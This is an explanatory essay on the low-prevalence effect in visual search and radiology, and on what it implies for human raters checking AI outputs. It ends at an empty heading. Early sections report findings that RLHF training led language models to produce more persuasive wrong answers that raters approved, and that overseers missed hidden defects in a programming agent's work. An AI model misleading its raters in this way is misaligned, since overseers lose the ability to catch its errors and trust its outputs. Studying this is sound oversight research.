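# The low-prevalence effect and whether raters miss more errors as AI models improve

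## Rare errors and the people who check for them

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call the thing being searched for, such as a knife in a suitcase or a tumour in a mammogram, a target, and they call the share of items that contain a target its prevalence. Prevalence is well below 1% in airport baggage checks and cancer screening, but 50% in a typical laboratory task. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled the results of 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and note that miss rates in experiments have climbed from 10% to 30 or 40% when researchers changed only prevalence.

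A similar worry applies to people who check the output of AI systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make fewer mistakes with each version, at least on many of the measures their developers publish. If so, the people checking for mistakes are looking for something that keeps getting rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise rather than fall, because human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately. This assumes that people who read AI output miss rare errors as inspectors do, which needs separate evidence.

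### What a rater does

A rater is a person who judges AI outputs as acceptable or wrong, often to help train or evaluate a model. An experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, is a fair example of this work. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each rater saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer science students judged computer programs instead, with ten minutes for each program and the option to write and run their own tests. Both groups stated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

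Models learn from such judgments during training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score higher with the reward model. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which updates the language model from the human judgments without a separate reward model (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025).

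Both procedures treat the rater's verdict as correct. Developers could instead have experts judge outputs without a time limit, but Wen and colleagues describe that as too expensive at scale. When a rater approves a wrong output, it enters the data as an example of good work. The reward model learns to score similar outputs highly, and the language model learns to produce more of them. Flagging a good answer also puts a false label into the data, but that mistake is easier to find wherever someone rechecks flagged outputs, since approved ones are seldom rechecked.

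Human error can affect even training that doesn't use raters' approvals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with a stored reference answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces false rewards to incorrect reference answers and faulty comparisons.

Raters' approvals also determine which answers count as correct when developers test models. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle both images and text, kept a worked solution to a mathematics problem only if a majority of three experts judged it fully correct. If two of the three experts overlook a faulty step, the faulty solution becomes the "correct" half of a test item, and a reward model that rightly ranks it low loses a point.

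The comparison with search applies when a rater accepts or rejects a single output. Many raters instead pick the better of two outputs, and neither choice means "there is nothing here".

### From search to rating

A rater's target is a wrong output. Flagging an output corresponds to answering "target present" in a search task, and approving it corresponds to answering "no target". Each judgment has one of four outcomes.

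| | Rater flags the output | Rater approves the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is acceptable** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater approves. A rater who approves 4 of 20 wrong outputs has a miss rate of 20% and a hit rate of 80%, whether those 20 came in a batch of a hundred or of ten thousand. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the rater flags.

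Some AI papers reverse these labels. Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong output a "false positive" because the rater has judged it correct. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), which describes a language model that checks application forms, likewise uses "false positive" for an error that the system fails to detect and "false negative" for a flag where there is no error. In the table, the first is a miss and the second is a false alarm.

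With the labels translated, Wen and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on question-answering after one form of RLHF, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. Rarer errors cannot explain the rise, because the training barely changed how often the model was right, and the researchers computed both rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The wrong answers had become more persuasive. A better model might well make errors that are both rarer and harder to see, and tracking only the miss rate would not show which of the two caused raters to miss more.

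People who oversee AI miss errors in other settings too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing errors that the researchers had inserted. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. Neither finding isolates any effect of rarity.

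It is not controversial to apply signal detection theory, which search researchers use, to human oversight of AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to analyse the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds a broader framework for human oversight on that idea, and its first condition for successful monitoring is that people can notice the relevant cues and tell them apart. But a rater reads an argument or a program, while a baggage officer scans an image, so the two may not behave alike even if the same definitions apply to both.

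### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a rater can miss more errors. The rater may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from acceptable ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but require stronger evidence before flagging an error.

The theory, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out in a short primer, places the evidence for each decision on a single scale. Every output gives the rater some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look fine and some good answers look odd. The rater sets a cut-off on the scale and flags whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, describes where the cut-off lies. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm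 rate, with formulas that appear, for example, in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

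The formulas for d′ and c follow from a model with two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Impressions from acceptable outputs are centred on 0, those from wrong outputs are centred on d′, and the rater flags everything above a cut-off k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the first curve above k, so its z is −k. The hit rate is the part of the second curve above k, so its z is d′ − k. Subtracting the false-alarm z from the hit z gives d′. Adding the two and multiplying by −½ gives c, which equals k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves. When c is 0, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal.

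A higher c means fewer flags, so more misses and fewer false alarms. Search researchers call a rise in c a conservative shift because the observer has become more reluctant to report a target. The term is likely to mislead when applied to raters, because a conservative rater in this sense approves more readily.

Suppose a rater flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of acceptable ones. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ ≈ 2.12 and c ≈ 0.22. Months later, the same rater flags 60% of wrong outputs and 3% of acceptable ones. The z values are now 0.25 and −1.88, so d′ ≈ 2.13 and c ≈ 0.81. The rater discriminates as well as before but misses 40% of errors instead of 20%. Only the cut-off has moved, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. According to Caruso and colleagues, rarity mainly produces this kind of change in visual search.

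Overall accuracy would hide the increase in missed errors. In a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong, the rater in the first state misses 10 errors and wrongly flags 95 good outputs, for 105 mistakes in all. In the second state the rater misses 20 errors and wrongly flags about 28 good outputs, so accuracy rises from 89.5% to roughly 95%. These numbers are invented, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a comparison of two designs for AI decision aids, found something similar. Overall accuracy was similar across its groups, but the people who received outright recommendations from the AI required less evidence than the others before deciding.

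Rare errors also make d′ and c harder to measure. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so researchers replace it with a slightly lower figure. Caruso and colleagues used the common rule 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of targets. Under this rule, a rater who catches all 20 wrong outputs in a batch gets a hit rate of 97.5% and a z of 1.96, while a rater who catches all 5 in another batch gets 90% and a z of 1.28. If their false-alarm rates match, the second rater's measured sensitivity is lower only because that batch had fewer wrong outputs.

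### How far model errors have become rarer

The claim that wrong outputs are becoming rarer rests largely on developers' own figures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, reports a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. But OpenAI lists the benchmark among its alignment tests, and the accompanying text discusses misleading claims the model makes about its own capabilities, so the large drop is probably weak evidence about errors in history or arithmetic. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company had reproduced any of the launch figures at the time of release.

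Measures of ordinary factual error come closer to a rater's task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had complained of a factual error, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The second number matters more to a rater who must accept or reject a whole response, since one false claim makes the response wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a further fall on a similar collection of conversations, but warns that these conversations are especially error-prone, so their error rates should be much higher than in everyday use. The selection of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement, because users flagged them after an earlier model had failed, and a later model could do better on them without improving as much elsewhere.

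Other evidence is less encouraging. The AI company Vectara measures how often models make statements that a supplied document does not support. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that GPT-5 scored 1.4% on this test, barely better than the older GPT-4o's 1.49%. In its July 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

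Wrong outputs may stay common in raters' queues for some time after they have become rare in general use, because developers choose which outputs go to raters and may send the hardest ones. If errors do become rarer in the queue, research on visual search raises the question of whether raters approve a larger share of those that remain. Even if they do, the number of wrong outputs approved per thousand could rise or fall, depending on whether the miss rate rises faster than the error rate falls. One possible remedy to examine is placing outputs already known to be wrong in the queue, which might help raters catch the real errors.

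## Laboratory evidence that rare targets are missed more often

Vigilance experiments in the 1960s gave psychologists reason to expect a low-prevalence effect long before they found one in visual search. People watched or listened for an occasional signal, and they tended to report a smaller share of the signals when signals were rare. But those signals were brief, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Rarity might not affect someone who can look for as long as they like. Most laboratory search experiments couldn't test this, because the target usually appeared on half of the trials.

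### The first search experiments

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) built displays that loosely resembled X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. Twelve people searched the displays for a tool and reported whether one was there, receiving feedback and points. Each person did 200 trials with a tool present on 50% of them, 200 with a tool on 10%, and 2,000 with a tool on 1%. People missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

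At 1% prevalence, 2,000 trials contain only 20 tools, so the 30% miss rate comes from 240 tools across the whole group, of which people missed about 72. That is enough to show a rise from 7%, but not to estimate the new rate very precisely. The 1% condition was also ten times as long as the others, so people may have missed more tools because they were tired or bored. The 10% condition partly addresses this, because it was exactly as long as the 50% condition and the miss rate still more than doubled.

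Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), got much the same result with different images and no feedback. Each display held 3 to 18 separate grey photographs of toys, birds, clothing, food and sometimes a tool, on a plain white background. Before each set of 200 trials, they told participants whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, and warned them not to slip into answering "no target" automatically. Half the participants began with the high-prevalence trials and half with the low-prevalence ones, and the order made no systematic difference.

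Ten of the twenty participants could change their previous answer, and they missed far fewer rare tools than the other ten, who, like the people in the 2005 study, could not. This difference is evidence about what causes the misses. The table gives the miss and false-alarm rates that Fleck and Mitroff reported for the group that could not change answers, and the d′ and c calculated from those averages.

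| Prevalence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

This looks like a typical criterion shift. Sensitivity stays the same while the cut-off rises by 0.8 of a standard deviation, even though the experimenters had warned people about this tendency. However, the false-alarm rates are based on very few false alarms. Between them, the ten participants saw 1,000 displays without a tool at 50% prevalence, 1,800 at 10% and 9,800 at 2%, and made about seven, four and six false alarms respectively. If they had made twelve false alarms at 2% prevalence instead of six, d′ would be 3.5 and sensitivity would appear to have fallen slightly.

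The 2005 experiment has the same weakness, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. When people almost never mistake another object for a target, an experiment can show that they miss more targets when targets are rare, but it gives poor evidence on whether this is because they see targets less well or because they need more evidence before reporting one.

### Simulated X-rays

Wolfe and a larger team therefore needed harder images, in which a harmless object might be mistaken for a dangerous one. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), they had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. The images were confusing enough to produce a measurable number of false alarms.

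Misses roughly doubled when the researchers cut prevalence from 50% to 2%, but false alarms became rarer and d′ did not fall. If people had become worse at recognising weapons, d′ would have fallen, and the extra misses should have come without a matching drop in false alarms. A later paper, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), attributes the laboratory effect to changes in decision and response criteria.

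### Items much rarer than one in a hundred

Laboratory studies have trouble testing target prevalences below 1%. Showing someone 20 targets at a prevalence of 0.1% takes 20,000 trials. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got around this by using records of millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game whose players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for contraband.

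*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), reports that the game had 78 kinds of illegal item, from water bottles and scissors to guns and dynamite, and that 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, so they missed 73% of the rarest items and 8% of the more common ones.

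Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points. A drop from 1% to 0.1%, for example, lowers it about as much as a drop from 10% to 1%. Frequency accounted for roughly 92% of the variation in detection (adjusted R² = .92). The relationship can't hold at arbitrarily low frequencies, because detection can't fall below 0%.

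Earlier experiments by Wolfe, Fleck and their colleagues varied how often any target appeared. The game varied how often each kind of item appeared, and bags with rare items were mixed in with bags with common ones. Tiredness is thus a poor explanation for missing the rare items, because a tired player should miss common items too. Mitroff told APS that players seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item and give less priority to the rarest. Mammography has a similar structure, since about 0.5% of mammograms show a cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one particular sign of it.

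The dataset is large, but it lacks the control of an experiment, in which each player would have been assigned a random selection of rare items. Players necessarily had less practice with the rare items, some of which may also have been harder to recognise. Detection rates alone also cannot separate criterion from sensitivity. When a player flags a harmless bag, the false alarm is not tied to a particular kind of item, so there is no obvious false-alarm rate to compare with the hit rate for dynamite. The gap between 27% and 92% is too large to dismiss, but some of it could reflect unfamiliarity with the rare items.

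### Pooling the experiments

Caruso and colleagues tried to measure the effect across the whole search literature. They looked for published experiments that compared low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) and provided enough data to calculate both d′ and c. They found 62 comparisons in 29 publications, which include the 2007 X-ray study and Fleck and Mitroff's experiment but not the original 2005 experiment or the smartphone study.

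To combine experiments that used different tasks, they converted each comparison into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence average from the medium-prevalence average, so a negative g for the criterion (c) means that c was higher when targets were rare. A positive g for sensitivity means that people were worse at telling targets from non-targets when targets were rare.

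The pooled effect on the criterion was very large by the standards of psychology (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). If people's criteria follow a bell curve, about 96% of people at low prevalence demand more evidence than the average person does at medium prevalence.

A g of −1.80 means the shift is large compared with ordinary differences between people, but it can't be converted into a miss rate without more information. It also isn't a rise of 1.80 in c, because g is measured in standard deviations between people, whereas c is measured in standard deviations of the evidence curves. If people's criteria have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average c rises by 0.54, and an observer with a d′ of 2 and a starting c of 0.2 goes from missing 21% of targets to missing 40%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, c rises by 0.9 and the same observer ends up missing 54%.

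The size of the shift also varied between experiments. Caruso and colleagues estimate that about 64% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which they expect the result of a new study to fall, runs from −3.50 to −0.10. A new study would therefore probably find a shift in the same direction, but it could be close to zero.

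The pooled g for sensitivity was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. This effect is not statistically significant and is small next to the criterion effect, but the interval still allows a modest loss of sensitivity when targets are rare. The prediction interval for a new study is wider, from −0.66 to 0.92, so some tasks may well produce a real drop in sensitivity even if search tasks on average do not.

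### How far to trust the pooled figure

The true criterion shift is probably somewhat smaller than the estimate of −1.80. The less precise studies, generally the smaller ones, tended to report bigger shifts, and Egger's test for this pattern was significant (p = .013). Publication bias could produce the pattern if small studies were published only when they found large shifts, and Caruso and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed work. They think differences in study design are a more likely explanation. The test result also calls for caution because the standard error of g grows with g itself, which makes large effects look imprecise even without bias. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole effect, but the more precise studies showed the smallest shifts and deserve more attention than the average.

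Missing data are a bigger worry in some ways. Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 effects that met their criteria but could analyse fewer than half, because the original papers had not reported enough data. If researchers who found little effect were also less likely to publish full figures, the average would be too high, but nobody can check this without the missing data.

The calculation of c may also inflate the shift a little, because the correction for perfect hit rates and zero false-alarm rates depends on the number of trials. Low-prevalence conditions have few targets and many non-targets, which pushes c upwards. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment had 100 targets and 100 non-targets at 50% prevalence, and 20 targets and 980 non-targets at 2%. With those numbers, a person who made no mistakes in either condition would get a c of 0 in the first and 0.66 in the second, although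 their behaviour had not changed. Perfect scores on both measures must be unusual, but a person with no false alarms in either condition would still gain about 0.35 from the correction. The problem affects only c and d′, so it can't explain why the raw miss rates go up.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), also found a shift in criterion rather than sensitivity. In it, Todd Horowitz, who worked on the 2005 experiment, pooled 37 effects from 13 publications. Seven of those publications also appear in the newer analysis, so the two are not independent confirmations, but the newer one adds 22 others. They differ on a smaller point. Horowitz found weaker shifts with simulated baggage and stronger ones with simple shapes, while Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of image. They suggest that his result may have come from treating several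 effects from one publication as separate evidence, though they had too little data on shapes for a proper comparison.

### How rare is rare enough?

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when the two prevalence levels were further apart. For each additional percentage point between them, g became more negative by 0.054 (p = .015), so a comparison of 50% with 5% should show a shift about 0.8 larger than a comparison of 50% with 20%. This was one of two significant results among 24 tests. The other was a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. About one in 24 tests would reach significance by chance, so neither result is secure on its own. But the 2005 experiment and Fleck and Mitroff's replication both support the prevalence result, because their miss rates rose in steps as targets became rarer, with the 10% condition in the middle.

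The effect of extremely low prevalence is much less certain. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis lay between 2% and 5%, and few lay above 10% or below 1%. Caruso and colleagues describe the relationship as approximately linear. If it stayed linear, a drop in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% would change g by only about 0.05, because the drop is less than one percentage point. In the smartphone data, however, detection collapsed over roughly that range. Those data concern the rarity of particular items rather than of all targets together, so they don't refute a linear relationship. But so few experiments tested prevalence below 1% that there is little reason to assume the relationship stays linear there, and airport threats and screened cancers are both rarer than 1%.

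## Baggage officers, cytologists and radiologists

Most of the people in these laboratory experiments were amateurs, and nothing happened if they missed a gun. Professionals have training, often years of practice, and strong reasons to be careful, any of which might protect them from the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have tested this with airport officers, with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, and with radiologists.

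### Newly trained airport officers

Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport security officers. According to Hopkin's short report for Scientific American, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers were better at detecting them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, so researchers have considered short periods in which targets are common as a remedy.

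The fourth set also differed from the others in its feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, officers learned whether each answer was right only while targets were common. The officers also became more willing to report a target, and remained so when targets were rare again.

This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from prevalence. The fourth set followed three sets of practice and was the first with feedback, so the officers might have done better in it even if banned objects had stayed rare. Practice would also explain why they still did better in the fifth set. The lower criterion is some evidence against practice as the explanation, since getting better at recognising weapons should raise d′. But feedback could lower the criterion without any change in prevalence, by showing officers that they had been missing banned objects.

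The experiment suggests that training alone doesn't remove the effect. It can't test the value of experience, because the officers had hardly any.

### Cytologists in Boston and South Wales

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites an experiment on cervical cancer screening as evidence that prevalence affects experienced professionals. Two groups of cytologists, one in Boston and one in South Wales, judged photographs of cells taken through a microscope. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the South Wales group also marked where the abnormality was.

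The Boston cytologists missed 17% of the abnormalities when they were common and 30% when they were rare. In South Wales the miss rate rose by a similar amount, from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so the higher rates in South Wales don't mean that its cytologists were less skilled.

If sensitivity stayed the same, these figures imply that c rose by about 0.4 in both groups. That would be a sizeable shift for people judging material from their own profession. But they were judging photographs in an experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

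### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect under more realistic working conditions. They added images of known cancers to a hospital's routine breast screening, and later had some of the same radiologists read the same images in a laboratory.

Birdwell, a radiologist, selected 100 mammograms, 50 from women with cancer and 50 from women who had remained free of it for at least two years afterwards. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and record, then added the cases to the normal workload over nine months. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part, and each inserted case went to only one of them. None reported noticing that an inserted case seemed out of place. The software identified a case as a test only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report.

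The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that the radiologists also read roughly 7,000 real mammograms during the study. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 test cases, half of which had cancer, in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

This is the closest of these studies to a field test because the radiologists judged the same mammograms both times, once in the clinic as part of their job. In principle, only the surrounding cases changed. A version run entirely in the laboratory would need nearly 17,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers at a prevalence of 0.3%. The researchers also couldn't have raised prevalence to 50% in the clinic, because the radiologists would have noticed immediately.

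The table gives the published error rates, with the d′ and c that follow from them.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. At the laboratory miss rate, they would have missed 6. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 missed cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. One of the 7 was a 10 mm area of calcium deposits in a 56-year-old woman, for whom the clinic radiologist also had a mammogram from two years earlier for comparison. Six readers have more chances than one to find a cancer, so comparing the two miss rates is fairer than counting the cancers that somebody found later.

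False alarms were less common in the clinic, as expected from a criterion shift, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was also too small for a criterion shift to explain all the extra misses. If d′ had stayed at its laboratory value, a miss rate of 30% should have come with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, or 5 of the 50 normal mammograms, but the radiologists flagged 10.

Sensitivity may have fallen too, but the evidence for this is weak. If every reading is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the loss of d′ is roughly −0.2 to 1.0, which includes no loss. The criterion, c, rose by about 0.4, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.7. These intervals are approximate because the same radiologists and mammograms contributed many readings, but the evidence for a change in criterion is clearly stronger than the evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

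### What else changed between the clinic and the laboratory

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence was not the only difference between the clinic and the laboratory. They think motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. That seems right about effort, but real patients also give radiologists a reason to avoid false alarms. Flagging a normal mammogram in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while in the laboratory it affects no patient, so a radiologist can flag every doubtful shadow. That would produce fewer misses and more false alarms in the laboratory even if prevalence had no effect.

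This is probably the study's most serious problem. More careful readers or better equipment would mainly change d′, but a change in the consequences of false alarms would shift the criterion in the same way that rarity should, and we can't separate the two effects using the study's data.

Some of the other differences matter less. The laboratory session always came second, so the radiologists might have remembered some cases. But they didn't report remembering any, and the researchers excluded from the laboratory results any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. The six laboratory readers might also have been better than their colleagues. But they had read 41% of the inserted cases in the clinic, and the pattern was the same in those cases alone, although the smaller sample reduces the comparison's statistical power.

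Tiredness could have affected the radiologists in the laboratory session, where they read 100 mammograms in a row. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes how people's sensitivity can decline during a long session, and treats this separately from prevalence. But such a decline would have added misses in the laboratory, making the measured difference too small. Knowing they were being tested may have had the reverse effect by making the radiologists search more thoroughly than usual.

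Some of the 50 cancers were on mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, a year or two before another mammogram revealed the cancer. The clinic's 30% miss rate therefore doesn't show how many cancers its radiologists ordinarily miss, though it is at the top of the 20–30% range that Evans and colleagues quote for mammography in general. This selection can't explain the gap between the two settings, because the same cancers appeared in both.

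Evans and colleagues suggest a better comparison for future work, in which researchers could insert some cases into routine screening and others into the next stage, where radiologists examine women whose first mammogram looked suspicious. Cancer is much more common at that stage, and radiologists at both stages would believe that their decisions affected a patient. The two stages differ in other ways, but radiologists would have a reason to avoid false alarms at both.

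### Radiology studies that found no loss of accuracy

Ten years before the mammography study, David Gur and his colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers interpreted chest images. Fourteen readers looked for three kinds of abnormality at five levels of prevalence. Interstitial disease (disorders of the tissue around the lungs' air sacs) ranged from 28% of cases down to 3%, while lung nodules and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) ranged from 21% to 2%.

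The measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Readers rate their confidence that an abnormality is present, and the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate that each possible cut-off on the rating scale would produce. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

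AUC doesn't depend on where a reader puts the cut-off, so it is useful for comparing imaging equipment but doesn't measure criterion shifts. In the bell-curve model, an observer with a d′ of 2.1 has an AUC of about 0.93, whether the cut-off produces a miss rate of 20% or 40%. Gur's result is consistent with the search experiments, in which d′ also stayed roughly constant, but it doesn't show that radiologists would miss the same share of abnormalities at every prevalence.

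A later reanalysis by Gur's group, *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, is more troublesome because it examined the confidence ratings themselves and found that they rose as disease became rarer. When the prevalence of nodules fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from 15.4 to 20.1 for images without a nodule and from 52.6 to 57.6 for images with one. Ratings for the other two abnormalities also rose in both normal and abnormal images, and the overall trend was statistically significant.

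Evans and colleagues correctly cite this reanalysis as consistent with a criterion shift, but the shift is in the direction opposite to the low-prevalence effect. If the readers had flagged every image above a fixed rating, they would have flagged more images when disease was rare and so missed fewer abnormalities.

However, readers who rarely see an obvious nodule may rate a doubtful shadow higher simply because they have fewer striking cases to compare it with, and that wouldn't necessarily make them more willing to send a patient for another scan. The ratings are still evidence against the rule that rarity always makes experts more reluctant to report disease.

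The range of prevalence may explain why Gur and his colleagues did not see the usual effect, but it wouldn't explain why the ratings moved in the opposite direction. None of the three abnormalities appeared in more than 28% of cases, and a narrower gap in prevalence tends to produce a smaller shift. But the readers were looking for all three at once. If no case contained more than one, the share of cases with any of them fell sharply, from 70% to 7%.

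### Changing only what radiologists expect

Other researchers kept the images the same and changed what they told the radiologists about them. This removes the difference between clinic and laboratory, although it tests the effect of expecting disease to be rare rather than of seeing it rarely. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues asked 22 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the study, each radiologist read the set twice and was usually told to expect a different number of abnormal images each time. The numbers were 9, 15 and 22, and one group received no number for one of its readings. AUC did not differ significantly between these conditions.

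However, the radiologists apparently searched faster when they expected fewer abnormal images, with no measurable loss of accuracy. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* uses data from this experiment and a similar one by Reed's group. On normal images, radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds when they expected 30% of the images to be abnormal, and 17–18 seconds when they expected 73%.

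This is only moderately reassuring. With 22 radiologists split into three groups and only 15 abnormal images, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy. The lowest expected prevalence was 30%, about a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening. The measure was again AUC, so the radiologists might have changed their criterion without affecting the result.

*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), a larger experiment, found signs of such a change in 33 board-certified radiologists who searched 47 chest X-rays for cancer. The researchers influenced expectations through the patient's clinical history, which is closer to what happens in a hospital than announcing the number of abnormal images. Radiologists who expected more disease overcalled it, meaning they reported it too readily. This is the direction the search experiments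 would predict.

Much of the disagreement in radiology therefore comes from the choice of measure. AUC stayed about the same in the studies by Gur and Reed, as it should if rarity mainly affects the criterion. The rising confidence ratings are the main result this doesn't explain.

### Whether expertise makes a difference

Across the wider search literature, low prevalence appears to affect professionals too. Caruso and colleagues compared experiments on novices with experiments on radiologists and security officers, and found no significant difference in how much prevalence changed either c or d′.

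This doesn't establish that the two groups are equally susceptible. Novices and professionals often did different tasks in different studies, and differences between the studies could have hidden an advantage for professionals. The analysis also left out the study of newly trained airport officers. The analysis rules out any simple claim that expertise eliminates the effect, but expertise may still weaken it.

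The published miss rates are weak evidence that it might. In the 2007 laboratory experiment with simulated X-rays, the miss rate rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2%. If sensitivity stayed constant, c rose by about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 for both groups of cytologists and for the mammography readers. But the images and prevalence levels differed, and the clinic figure may partly reflect the consequences of false alarms, so this comparison could easily be wrong.

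Giving novices and experts the same task is more informative. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* did this with blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Experts and novices responded to prevalence in much the same way, adjusting their criterion to it only when they received feedback. In the main experiment, feedback did not improve d′.

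That result also makes the mammography study harder to explain. Feedback in a screening clinic is rare and slow, so if experts need it to adjust their criterion, radiologists should have shown little effect there. Radiologists may already know how rare cancer is in screening and not need to learn it case by case, whereas the cytologists and radiologists in the laboratory had no such history with the particular set of images they were shown. Radiologists may also set a stricter criterion in the clinic because false alarms have consequences there, in which case some of the difference between 12% and 30% would not be due to rarity.

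## What changes in the observer when targets become rare

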